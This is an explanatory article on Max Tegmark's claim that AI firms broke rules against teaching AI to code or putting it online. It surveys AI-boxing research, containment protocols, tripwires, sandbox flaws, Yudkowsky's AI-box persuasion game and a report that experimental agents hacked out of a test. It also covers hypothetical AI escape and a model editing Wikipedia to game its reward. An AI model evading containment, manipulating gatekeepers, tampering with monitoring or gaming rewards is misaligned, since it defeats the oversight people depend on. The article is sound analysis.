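# Max Tegmark's claim that AI companies broke the rules "don't teach it to code" and "don't connect it to the internet"

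## What Tegmark claimed

Max Tegmark is a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and wrote *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book about what advanced AI could mean for humanity. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that month. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Max Tegmark*, a TIME profile published later that year. The letter did not ask for an end to AI research. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, explained that the technology was moving fast, governments were moving slowly, and regulation needed time to catch up (quoted in Sharma, 2025).

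In the weeks after the letter, Tegmark also said that safety researchers had warned for years against teaching AI to write code and against connecting it to the internet (hereafter "the two rules"), and that the industry had done both anyway.

### The podcast and the essay

Tegmark made the accusation on 13 April 2023 in episode 371 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the section titled "Maintaining control". Fridman had just described the view of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that companies should release AI early and often while it is still fairly weak, learn from what happens, and halt when they see signs of human-level ability. Tegmark replied that "a lot of safety researchers" had long held that the most dangerous thing to do with an AI is to teach it to write code, because that is the first step towards recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same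 faster). He then said "oops" and that we had done it. He said the same about another high risk, connecting AI to the internet and letting it visit websites, download things on its own and talk to people. The quotations come from automatic captions of the clip *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*.

Tegmark then said Russell had also warned against teaching AI about humans, above all about human psychology and how to manipulate people. By this rule, AI could be taught what it needs to cure cancer but should not be allowed to read Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. As an example of the rule already being broken, Tegmark cited social media recommendation algorithms, which predate chatbots and had learned to hold people's attention by making them angry.

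Automatic captions are poor evidence for single words, and these get Yudkowsky's name wrong, among others. Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary of the whole episode, matches the captions on coding, the internet and psychology. However, it presents the first two as high-risk activities to avoid and doesn't mention safety researchers, so the captions are the only evidence that Tegmark attributed the advice to them in the podcast.

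The summary also covers two later passages. In one, Tegmark expressed fear of the public API as well, an interface that lets other people's software use an AI model. In the other, he gave his own view that companies should not let large language models train on code or even read it, which was stricter than anything in the earlier exchange.

Tegmark (2023) put the accusation in writing twelve days after the episode, in the TIME essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. The essay compares public reactions to AI with reactions to an approaching asteroid in a satirical film. It lists four "don'ts" for powerful AI under the mock reassurance that we have already taken all necessary precautions.

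| Item in the essay | Reason in the essay | Counterpart in the podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Don't teach it to code | Coding makes recursive self-improvement easier | The first step towards recursive self-improvement |
| Don't connect it to the internet | It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and nothing about manipulating them or gaining power | It could browse, download and talk to people on its own |
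| Don't give it a public API | Malicious people could build it into their own code | Anyone could build agents that call the model again and again |
| Don't start an arms race | A race rewards speed over safety | Tegmark discussed the race at length, but as the cause of the problem |

The industry, he concluded, had shown that it could not regulate itself, "by violating all of these rules".

Tegmark had told Fridman that researchers warned something was dangerous and people did it anyway. In TIME he instead described rules and violations of them. He also became vaguer about the source. He had attributed the warnings to "a lot of safety researchers", who could in principle be named, but he attributed the rules to "conventional past wisdom", which belongs to nobody in particular. He introduced the list conditionally, writing that if you were to summarize that wisdom, it "might start like this".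 He wrote the four items himself, in April 2023, as a summary of what he took others to have thought, rather than citing a document that contained them.

In the essay, Tegmark also dropped Russell's name from the warning and made it part of the reason for staying off the internet. He kept the API item in its place but gave a different reason for it. According to Video Highlight, in the podcast he worried about agents, AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps. GPT-4 by itself only answered questions, but anyone with API access could write a program that repeatedly asked it what to do next and carried out the answer. In the essay, he worries about bad people instead.

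Readers blurred these distinctions further. Maggie Harrison Dupré's article for the website Futurism, *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, reported that Tegmark thought we shouldn't have taught AI to code, connected it to the internet or given it a public API. That is a fair account of his opinion, but it omits his historical claim that people had said so beforehand. The newsletter post *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI* did repeat the historical claim, but treated it as settled.

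### How each rule would reduce the danger

The argument behind the coding rule goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, this machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

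Tegmark also argues that AI could speed up technological progress. People have always used this year's technology to build next year's, and that alone explains a good deal of exponential growth, including the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. But human research sets the pace, and it takes years. As AI takes over more of the work from people, the time for one doubling might shrink to weeks or hours. Ten doublings, which multiply a quantity by about a thousand, would take ten weeks at one a week, compared with a decade at one a year. Tegmark expects such growth to end only where physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do.

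Coding matters to the argument because AI systems are software, so an AI that can program can do part of the work of building its successor, and eventually perhaps all of it. Without that skill, it can at most advise the people who do the work, and progress stays at their speed. Fridman and Tegmark discussed a mild version that already existed in 2023, the coding assistant. If such a tool makes programmers five times faster, a generation of improvement that used to take five years of programming takes one.

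Some researchers doubt that language models could improve themselves quickly. Tegmark answers that Good never assumed the design would stay the same. Humans became more capable by inventing printing, universities and computers, not by growing bigger brains. Better designs for AI must exist, he argues, since Einstein's brain was better at physics than GPT-4 after training on far less data, and ran on 12 watts. So he was picturing somebody using a coding model to find its replacement, rather than GPT-4 rewriting itself. This explains why he complained about coding in a model he did not find frightening (he told Fridman that GPT-4 was a "baby"). On his reasoning, the rule has to apply early, while the models are still too weak to do much harm themselves.

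The internet rule is a form of boxing, or containment, which means keeping an AI system in a closed computing environment with restricted contact with people and other computers. Tegmark argues that a superintelligent system with almost any open-ended goal would try to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. Many of those resources are online. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he gives the example of an AI that needs more computing power and can rent it in the cloud, paying with what it earns from selling services. Keeping the system offline prevents this while developers study it.

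The warning about psychology is there because an AI in a box can still communicate with the people who operate it. If it understands people well enough, it might persuade them to let it out. Tegmark made this point about social media algorithms, whose skill at manipulation serves companies for now but could later help an AI get past "whatever safety precautions" its makers had put in place.

Tegmark's rule about the internet combines two precautions: removing an AI's network connection, which limits what it can do, and restricting what it reads, which limits what it can learn about people. A machine with no connection but a saved copy of much of the web would satisfy the first and fail the second. Tegmark stressed the first in the podcast and the second in the essay, so whether earlier writers had given the same advice depends on which precaution is meant.

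### What Tegmark asked for later

Tegmark continued to warn about AI, but what he asked for changed. In May 2025 he urged companies to calculate the odds of losing control of a highly advanced system before releasing it, as physicists had calculated the dangers of the first nuclear test before carrying it out. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he calculated a 90% probability that such a system would pose an existential threat.

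The closest thing to a test of whether Tegmark still held to the list came in July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. OpenAI had just disclosed that experimental AI agents had hacked their way out of a controlled test and into other companies' computers. Tegmark called the episode a canary in the coal mine, but he repeated neither rule, even though the incident was an obvious occasion to bring up the one about the internet. He said AI was getting particularly good at writing programs, which was why companies were trying so hard to have it improve itself. He called for a "red line" against recursive self-improvement that nobody would be allowed to cross, and for safety standards that AI companies would have to meet before releasing a product, as restaurants and drug makers do.

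One interview does not show that he had given up the list, but his demand had changed, though his underlying fear was still the same as Good's. In 2026 he objected to recursive self-improvement itself, rather than to an ingredient of it as he had in 2023. He also no longer appealed to what researchers had once considered wise, and wanted governments to make and enforce the rules.

Tegmark's own safety proposal needs an AI that is very good at code. In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, he proposed using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having AI turn these into formally verified software, meaning programs that come with a mathematical proof that they do what their specification requires. People would deploy the verified programs but not the networks themselves. He had already suggested similar ideas in the 2023 episode.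 According to Video Highlight's summary, he said that computers should refuse to run code unless it came with a proof that it was trustworthy, and that people should extract what AI learns into a form they can verify. A flat ban on teaching AI to code would rule out his proposal, so the two are consistent only if his real objection is to AI that builds more powerful AI without human control.

### Four claims in one

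Between his remarks on the internet and on Russell, Tegmark told Fridman about a tweet that had given him one of his best laughs in a while. It was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In Tegmark's retelling, Yudkowsky wrote that people used to call him stupid for worrying, because developers who got to really strong AI would obviously never connect it to the internet and would keep it in a box where they could study it. Yudkowsky described the current attitude as "LOL let's make a chatbot".

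Tegmark was paraphrasing, so the exact wording should carry no weight. In his account, Yudkowsky's critics dismissed a worry by predicting that developers would keep AI offline. That prediction was wrong, but developers didn't break a rule by acting contrary to it. At most, the word "obviously" suggests that the critics thought of isolation as common sense, which is not the same as an agreed standard.

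Four words keep such things apart:

- *Advice* is a recommendation, which the listener may ignore.
- A *norm* is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow and criticise one another for breaking.
- A *prediction* is a statement about what people will do.
- A *commitment* is a company's promise about its own conduct.

Tegmark's accusation then comes apart into four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

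1. Safety researchers gave the advice. Texts from before 2023 can settle this, provided they concern coding and internet access and not AI risk in general.
2. The advice was a norm. For this, texts that recommend something are not enough. There would have to be signs that AI developers expected it of each other, or that colleagues objected when somebody ignored it.
3. Companies acted against it. The record of what they trained, released and wrote about their reasons bears on this.
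4. Their conduct shows that the industry cannot regulate itself.

By using the word "violating", Tegmark asserts that the industry had these rules without arguing that it did, and his last claim seems to depend on that. An industry that breaks its own rules has plainly failed to regulate itself. If it never had the rules, the charge is only that companies, left alone, did not adopt precautions that some outsiders thought essential. That charge is weaker, and it raises the question of whether the precautions were any good.

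Yet much of what Tegmark wrote next supports the weaker version. He believed AI leaders had the best intentions, and he did not accuse them of breaking a promise. He noted that neither Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had agreed to the six-month pause. He argued that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for them to slow down, and that no company could pause alone. This argument does not depend on developers having known about the two rules.

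## What safety writers advised before 2023

### The story of the Omega Team

Tegmark had thought about both precautions years before the TIME essay. *Life 3.0* opens with a story about a group of researchers, the Omega Team, who secretly build an AI called Prometheus inside an AI company (Tegmark, 2017). They carefully keep Prometheus off the internet, even though this disadvantages the team, but they teach it to code.

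Prometheus runs in a guarded room on computers with no internet connection. It can send messages and documents only to one computer that the researchers control. They isolate it because they don't know how its goals will change as it improves itself.

The team takes a different precaution with the programs that Prometheus writes, because it wants to earn money by running them online but can't fully understand what they do. It runs them inside a virtual machine, a program that simulates a computer, with no keyboard, screen or network. For a transcription job, one audio file goes in and one text document comes out. The team then wipes the memory and reinstalls the program, so it can't carry anything it learned into the next task.

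Computer games look like the most profitable product, but the team's security specialist objects to them. A game needs full access to the player's hardware, so it can't run in the box, and a curious player might take the code apart. The team gives up games and, for the same reason, the rest of the software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It makes animated films instead, because Prometheus can't use a film to break out. Later it also refuses to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly.

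The team teaches Prometheus to code because it wants the self-improvement that Tegmark would give in 2023 as the reason not to teach AI to code. The team's members believe Good's argument about the intelligence explosion, so they make Prometheus extraordinarily good at programming AI systems, while its social skills, for example, remain far below a human's. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, and it finishes its first redesign of itself by ten. By two in the afternoon its fifth version has beaten all their expectations, and by nightfall they are using the tenth.

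They also train Prometheus on a saved copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, Twitter and much of Facebook, ignoring the part of the internet rule about what an AI may read. They later use what Prometheus has learned about people to make video series that shift viewers' political opinions. Its isolation also becomes doubtful, because about a year into the story Prometheus monitors the internet in real time to find news, and the prelude never explains how a disconnected machine does that.

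The prelude shows that in 2017 Tegmark saw isolation as what a cautious team would do, and programming as the skill that could set off an intelligence explosion. But it is a story, which is weak evidence of what he advised. The team's leader calls the plan extremely dangerous, and Tegmark ends by asking readers whether they would want anything like it to happen, so he was hardly recommending it. He wasn't telling developers to avoid teaching AI to code either.

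In the prelude, the Omegas use Prometheus to take over the world, and it never escapes, so the danger comes from its owners. Chapter 4 returns to the story with darker endings. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, the team could use Prometheus to set up a police state, or Prometheus could break free. To explain why Prometheus would want to escape, Tegmark asks you to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five, and that a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and wants you to help humanity flourish. Explaining everything to them from inside the cell would be frustratingly slow, and you might well decide to get out, even if you wished them only good.

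### Keeping AI in a box

The idea of boxing is much older than *Life 3.0*. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for writing about nanotechnology, suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines smarter than themselves, study the machines' output and use it safely. By 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky had heard the suggestion so often that he devised a game to show why it would fail.

In the AI-box experiment, Yudkowsky played an AI and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win by refusing to let the AI out, however good its arguments, and Yudkowsky would then pay $10 in the first game or $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He has never published the conversations.

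Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal. Five games between humans, with secret transcripts, can't show what a superintelligence could do, but they make it harder to be sure that a person who has resolved to refuse will keep refusing.

Yudkowsky thought that sealed hardware might hold an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a more intelligent one would talk its way out, because "humans are not secure". He was arguing against people who thought a box would make superhuman AI safe, so he is awkward to cite in support of a rule in favour of boxing, although he clearly didn't think that connecting such an AI to the internet was a better idea. In the rules of the game, he gave the example of a gatekeeper allowing the AI "input-only access" to the internet, so that it could request web pages, as a concession that a real AI could obviously use to get loose. Because the requests themselves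 carry information out of the box, even an AI that can only look things up online is no longer contained by this standard.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" version of the intelligence explosion, in which people would create AI inside a simulated world and keep it there while they studied its behaviour. He thought simulated evolution was the most promising way to reach superhuman AI, so the same simulation could both produce the AI and confine it. This is stricter than removing a network connection, because the AI isn't supposed to learn that there is an outside world. But Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape a virtual world would almost certainly succeed.

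Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, treated this as a computer security problem. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he proposed a protocol for confining a superintelligence more securely. It restricted what the AI could say as well as where it could go. One measure limited its output to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anybody read them, so that it could not use them to persuade people. He claimed only that such a protocol might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI.

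In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle, a system that only answers questions. They considered an oracle probably safer than an AI that is free to act, but still dangerous, since the people asking the questions would have to act on the answers.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) predicted that owners would turn even safe oracles into systems that act by themselves. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person.) Trading software earns more if it doesn't have to wait for a human to approve each trade. Armed forces were already moving from weapons that needed a human's permission to weapons that a human merely supervised. Once competitors hand over control, anyone who keeps a person in charge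 of each decision falls behind.

Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that commercial pressure would lead developers to stop isolating powerful AI, which is roughly what Tegmark later accused them of doing. This prediction is some evidence that isolation was not a norm, because safety researchers would have had less reason to make it if they had believed that developers expected one another to keep such AI isolated.

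### How strict the box should be

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) gave the most practical advice, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. The guidelines expanded on their 2016 paper *The AGI Containment Problem*, in which they treated the absence of internet access as the most obvious restriction. They wanted containment mainly so that developers could test an AGI without letting it cheat on the tests, tamper with the monitoring or copy itself to other computers. They didn't think containment would keep people safe permanently. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, had likewise called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run.

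They also considered the simplest version of the internet rule, unplugging the machine from the internet. They wrote that this is possible in a laboratory but does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. Their design therefore put several different barriers around the AI, along with tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down if it appears to be doing something dangerous. They took the idea of tripwires from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

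They had little faith in any single barrier. They checked a public database of security flaws and found that every major virtual machine and sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) that they looked at had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years. In the same year, Tegmark wrote that software inside the Omegas' virtual machine could no more get out than people can travel faster than light. That is true of an ideal virtual machine, but real ones had bugs that a clever enough program might find.

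Strict containment also costs a great deal. In the 2016 paper they had already remarked that the measures others proposed seemed too burdensome for projects facing competition. In 2017 they sorted the measures into three levels:

- *Heavy containment* should hold even a superintelligence. Examples include the shuffled yes-or-no answers and running the AI in encrypted form.
- *Medium containment* adds modest costs, for example by preventing the AI from gathering information about its researchers between runs.
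- *Light containment* uses cheap, convenient tools such as firewalls and software sandboxes.

They expected any team that used heavy containment to fall behind its competitors. They thought responsible researchers might accept medium containment once they knew they were close to human-level AI.

Light containment is the most relevant level for judging Tegmark's accusation because Babcock and colleagues recommended it particularly to groups that didn't yet have an AGI, so that one couldn't escape before they noticed they had built it. Most of the boxing literature concerned AI at or above human level, usually while its makers were still testing it. A company could have accepted nearly all of that literature in 2023 and still connected GPT-4 to the internet, on the grounds that GPT-4 was nowhere near that level. The recommendation of light containment resembles Tegmark's view that precautions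 have to start early, and it is the best evidence that somebody had given companies like OpenAI this kind of advice. However, a firewall or sandbox can restrict an AI's internet access without removing it.

Tegmark was well placed to know about this work. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with him, helped fund both papers, as did a fund called Effective Altruism Ventures. The 2016 paper doesn't list the institute as a funder, but in 2017 Yampolskiy thanked the institute and Elon Musk for partly funding his work.

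In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that perfect containment was impossible even in theory. They relied on the mathematician Alan Turing's proof from the 1930s that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If somebody had a perfect method for telling whether a program would ever harm people, they could use it to solve Turing's problem. They would write a program that runs some other program to its end and then does something harmful. This program does harm only if the other one stops, so the method would reveal whether the other one stops, which Turing proved no method can always do. The argument rules out certainty about every possible program, but it doesn't show that any particular containment system would fail, and people who keep a machine offline may only be trying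 to reduce the risk.

For years before 2023, safety researchers advised keeping powerful AI off the internet, though they were also the people who most doubted that this would work for long.

### Advice about coding

There is much less evidence that safety writers advised the coding rule. No safety researcher is known to have said before 2021 that developers shouldn't teach AI to write code.

Researchers knew that programming was a dangerous skill for an AI to have. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could give an AI great influence, including hacking, social manipulation and "intelligence amplification", which includes programming AI. But listing programming as a source of power is not the same as advising developers to leave it out.

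Babcock and colleagues came closest to advising against teaching an AI to code. They wanted to control what a contained AGI could read, and their examples of sensitive material included cybersecurity books, manuals for the software and hardware it ran on, and general writing about computing. An AI that had never seen any of this would probably be a poor programmer. However, they wanted to withhold the material so that the AI couldn't work out how its container was built and attack it. They didn't mention Tegmark's reason, which was to prevent recursive self-improvement.

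They thought an AGI's capacity for recursive self-improvement was especially important to monitor and control, and they suggested a tripwire that would shut the AGI down if it had modified itself. Their guidelines advise against letting an AI rewrite itself, which is much narrower than Tegmark's rule against teaching it to code. An AI that writes a web page for a customer would break his rule without setting off the tripwire.

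Researchers may have given the broader advice in conversation, at conferences or in some obscure post. Tegmark knew many of them and may have been remembering what they told him. The rule also follows fairly naturally from Good's argument. But if as many researchers held this view as Tegmark said, it's odd that they published so little about it when they wrote at such length about boxes. The prelude to *Life 3.0* makes it odder still, because Tegmark could easily have had someone on the team object to teaching Prometheus to program, but the security specialist objects to computer games instead.

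### Advice about human psychology

Tegmark credited Stuart Russell with the warning against teaching AI about human psychology, but didn't say where Russell had given it. The advice did appear in print before 2023. Babcock and colleagues included books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship in their list of sensitive material, and pointed out that a somewhat more sophisticated AGI could learn psychology from novels. As an easy precaution, they suggested not giving the AI such material, perhaps with the help of a content filter. They thought this would be acceptable for many uses of AGI.

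They also saw a serious problem with hiding information about people from an AI. One of the main hopes for making advanced AI safe is value learning, in which an AI works out what people want and helps them get it. Russell is among the best-known supporters of this approach. It requires an AI to learn a good deal about people, and some of that knowledge would also help the AI manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues hoped that developers might find a subset of information that was enough for value learning but not for manipulation. They expected, though, that value learning would make hiding information less effective, so developers would need other protections. An absolute ban on teaching AI about people would therefore help containment but hinder value learning, which many researchers, including Babcock and colleagues, hoped would eventually make containment unnecessary.

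### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, AI researchers and others at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on 23 principles for developing AI. According to SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a principle needed the support of at least 90% of the participants to make the list. Most of the boxing literature consists of proposals by a few authors, so the Asilomar list is much better evidence of what the field as a whole would accept.

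One principle, on recursive self-improvement, requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It doesn't forbid building such systems or specify the measures. A developer could comply by keeping the system offline, but could also argue that good monitoring was enough.

None of the 23 principles mentions teaching AI to code or connecting it to the internet. The closest match to anything on Tegmark's TIME list is the principle that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, which resembles his fourth item, about arms races. General wording was probably easier to pass under the 90% threshold, so some participants may have wanted more specific rules but failed to get enough support. If so, the two rules didn't have the field's general agreement in 2017, even at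 a conference organised by Tegmark's own institute.

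## What the companies did and the reasons they gave

### The order of events

By the time Tegmark said "oops" in April 2023, companies had been doing the things on his list for up to three years.

| Date | Release | Item on Tegmark's list |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers an API to its language model GPT-3, at first by invitation | Public API |
| June 2021 | GitHub, which Microsoft owns, previews the coding assistant Copilot | Coding |
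| July 2021 | OpenAI publishes a paper on Codex, the family of models behind Copilot | Coding |
| July 2021 | Facebook releases BlenderBot 2, a chatbot that searches the internet | Internet |
| December 2021 | OpenAI publishes a paper on WebGPT, a model that browses the web | Internet |
| February 2023 | Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing | Internet |
| March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins that connect ChatGPT to the web and other services | Internet |

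In 2021, Facebook connected a language model to a search engine, about five months before OpenAI published WebGPT. The plugins came three weeks before the podcast, which may be why the subject was on Tegmark's mind, but anyone who thought web access broke a rule could have objected in 2021.

### Codex

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, reported that GPT-3 could produce simple programs from short descriptions, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specifically for that. Large collections of text tend to contain code, so a company that wanted to strictly follow Tegmark's rule "don't teach it to code" would have had to find and remove the code in its training data.

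In May 2020 OpenAI collected more code, taking Python programs from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It filtered these down to 159 gigabytes and trained versions of GPT-3 on them to make Codex. The researchers then wrote 164 small programming problems, each with automatic tests to check whether a solution worked. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, a model from outside OpenAI, solved 11.4%, though only 8% of its training text came from GitHub. When Codex had 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 70.2% of them at least once.

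The researchers thought Codex could help programmers understand unfamiliar projects and let people who can't program turn a description into draft code. They expected most readers to find the benefits obvious, so they mostly discussed the risks. They worried that beginners would trust bad code, that criminals might use later models to write malicious software, and that programmers might lose work.

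They also tested whether Codex did what its users wanted. They put three worked examples in front of each new problem, and in some runs the examples contained subtle bugs. After buggy examples, Codex wrote worse code than it could, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. They expected this kind of problem to become more dangerous as models improved, and warned that a very capable model might one day write harmful code that looked good even on careful inspection.

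Tegmark's own reason for the coding rule barely comes up in the companies' papers. In an appendix on misuse, Chen and colleagues noted that Codex might speed up some machine learning work, since it was "somewhat effective" at writing routine machine learning code. In that passage they were concerned about what people might do with the results, and didn't consider an AI that builds its own successor. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) listed faster progress in potentially destabilizing technical fields among the hazards of code-writing models. It added that the models' safety effects were still unknown or unexplored, about a year after programmers began using Copilot.

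OpenAI did put limits on Codex. The researchers ran the programs it wrote in a sandbox with a firewall that blocked every network connection except those needed to control the experiment, because generated programs are often wrong and GitHub contains some malicious ones. For products, they recommended that people review the code, and that a company offering a model through an API vet its users, monitor them and limit how much they could do. On this view an API is a safety measure, whereas Tegmark listed the public API as a violation. Both views have some merit, because a company can cut off a customer who abuses the API, but only after noticing the abuse, and it can't foresee everything that customers will build.

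Chen and colleagues wrote that they hoped to "encourage a norm of performing detailed impact analysis" in major machine learning projects. That norm would allow a company to teach its models to code, provided that it studied the consequences.

### WebGPT and the burden of proof

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) discusses the internet rule more directly. It describes a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by looking things up in a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current web page and a short summary of its progress. It could reply only with one of a few commands, such as search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer and cited the passages it had quoted.

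OpenAI trained WebGPT on about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser as the model, and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. People preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Most of the questions came from Reddit.

The researchers wanted the model to cite sources so that people could check its claims, which is hard when a model answers from memory. They thanked two safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, for suggesting the project. It would be odd for Christiano and Barnes to propose it if safety researchers had generally regarded web access as off limits.

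In a section on the risks of live web access, the researchers considered what would happen if the model could fill in online forms. It might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, even if no human demonstrator had done so. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so a model that happened to do this would probably do it again.

They judged the actual risk to be "very low", because WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow links that already existed. They accepted that a capable enough system might get around such limits, citing *Crystal Society*, Max Harms's science fiction novel about an AI, but thought WebGPT was far too weak to do so. They also cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the more serious risks from much more capable models, and concluded that the burden of proof for giving a model web access should rise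 with its capabilities, "even at train time". As one possible safeguard they suggested tripwires, which Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had also recommended.

OpenAI's researchers therefore took the worry about AI on the internet seriously, but they didn't think it called for a ban. Their limits resemble the light containment that Babcock and colleagues recommended for developers far from human-level AI. They fall well short of Yudkowsky's standard, under which even letting an AI request web pages gave it a way to escape containment.

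This graduated standard has a clear advantage over Tegmark's flat rule, which would have stopped a weak model from looking up answers to Reddit questions. But somebody has to decide how capable a model is and how much proof is enough. Nakano and colleagues didn't propose a threshold or an outside judge, so the decision stayed with the company that wanted to release the model. A flat ban is much easier to check. It also prevents customers from coming to rely on web access, after which a company will find it hard to withhold that access from its next model on the grounds that the model is too capable.

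### ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI had an early opportunity to apply the higher burden of proof when it announced in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that ChatGPT would get web access. The company said that users had been asking for such tools and that a model limited to its training data soon goes out of date. It named WebGPT and BlenderBot 2 among the earlier projects that had motivated the plugins. OpenAI also had a competing product to match, from its partner Microsoft. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) described the plugins as putting ChatGPT on a par with Microsoft's new Bing, which already ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

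OpenAI set different limits for different plugins. Its own browser, much like WebGPT's, could retrieve pages but not submit forms. OpenAI said this reduced some risks without eliminating them. Its code interpreter, which let ChatGPT write and run Python programs, had no internet access. The company acknowledged that this made the tool less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". So in March 2023 OpenAI was still applying a version of the internet rule to the part of ChatGPT that ran code, although the word "initial" suggests that it expected to relax the restriction.

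Plugins from Instacart, Expedia, Zapier and other companies could connect ChatGPT to their services, so that it could act for a user, such as by ordering food, as well as read. Nakano and colleagues had called the risk of WebGPT very low because it couldn't do things like this. GPT-4 was also a much more capable model, so by their standard OpenAI now needed more proof of safety.

OpenAI did offer some evidence. It had asked people inside and outside the company to attack the system, and they found that plugins without safeguards could send spam and fraudulent emails or get around safety restrictions. The company said it had used these findings to design protections, and it first released plugins to a small number of users. It also mentioned the risk of "mistaken or misaligned actions taken by the model". But it didn't say in the announcement how well the protections worked, so it is hard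 for outsiders to judge whether the evidence had kept up with the model's abilities.

### Whether any company had promised

Tegmark cited no promise by any company to follow either rule, and neither the WebGPT paper nor the plugins announcement contains one. The statement about the burden of proof comes closest, but it was a group of researchers' opinion about what should happen, and it allowed web access. A company may have made a stricter promise elsewhere, but anyone accusing it of breaking that promise would have to cite it.

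People could also mistake a passage in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) for a promise. The post described OpenAI's plan to build AI that would help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI do what people intend. OpenAI said language models suited this work partly because training on internet text had already given them a lot of information about human values. It added that the models weren't independent agents with goals of their own, and that to do the research "they don't need unrestricted access to the internet".

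This remark was about what one kind of AI would need. It did not rule out anything for ChatGPT, and the word "unrestricted" leaves room for a browser like WebGPT's. OpenAI named future versions of WebGPT and Codex as possible foundations for its alignment research assistants, and said that much of the research could be done as coding tasks. The company hoped that AI systems would eventually work with people to make their own successors safer. Its safety plan relied on AI that could code and browse, and on AI helping to build better AI, which Tegmark's coding rule was supposed to prevent.

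### Code and self-improvement by late 2026

By late 2026, companies were selling, as ordinary products, agents that browse the web, operate computers, and write and run programs, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company was focusing its research on recursive self-improvement because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier" of AI research.

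Pachocki didn't say it was good for everyone to do this. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer, and he wanted governments to coordinate. His strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other people's AI. He came close to confirming Tegmark's 2023 argument that competition would push companies further than their leaders were comfortable going.

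It is harder to say whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In the interview, published on 29 November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to a faster release schedule. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so people were still doing part of the work. His statement is too general to show how large the effect was.

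METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the study in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It also estimated that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase.

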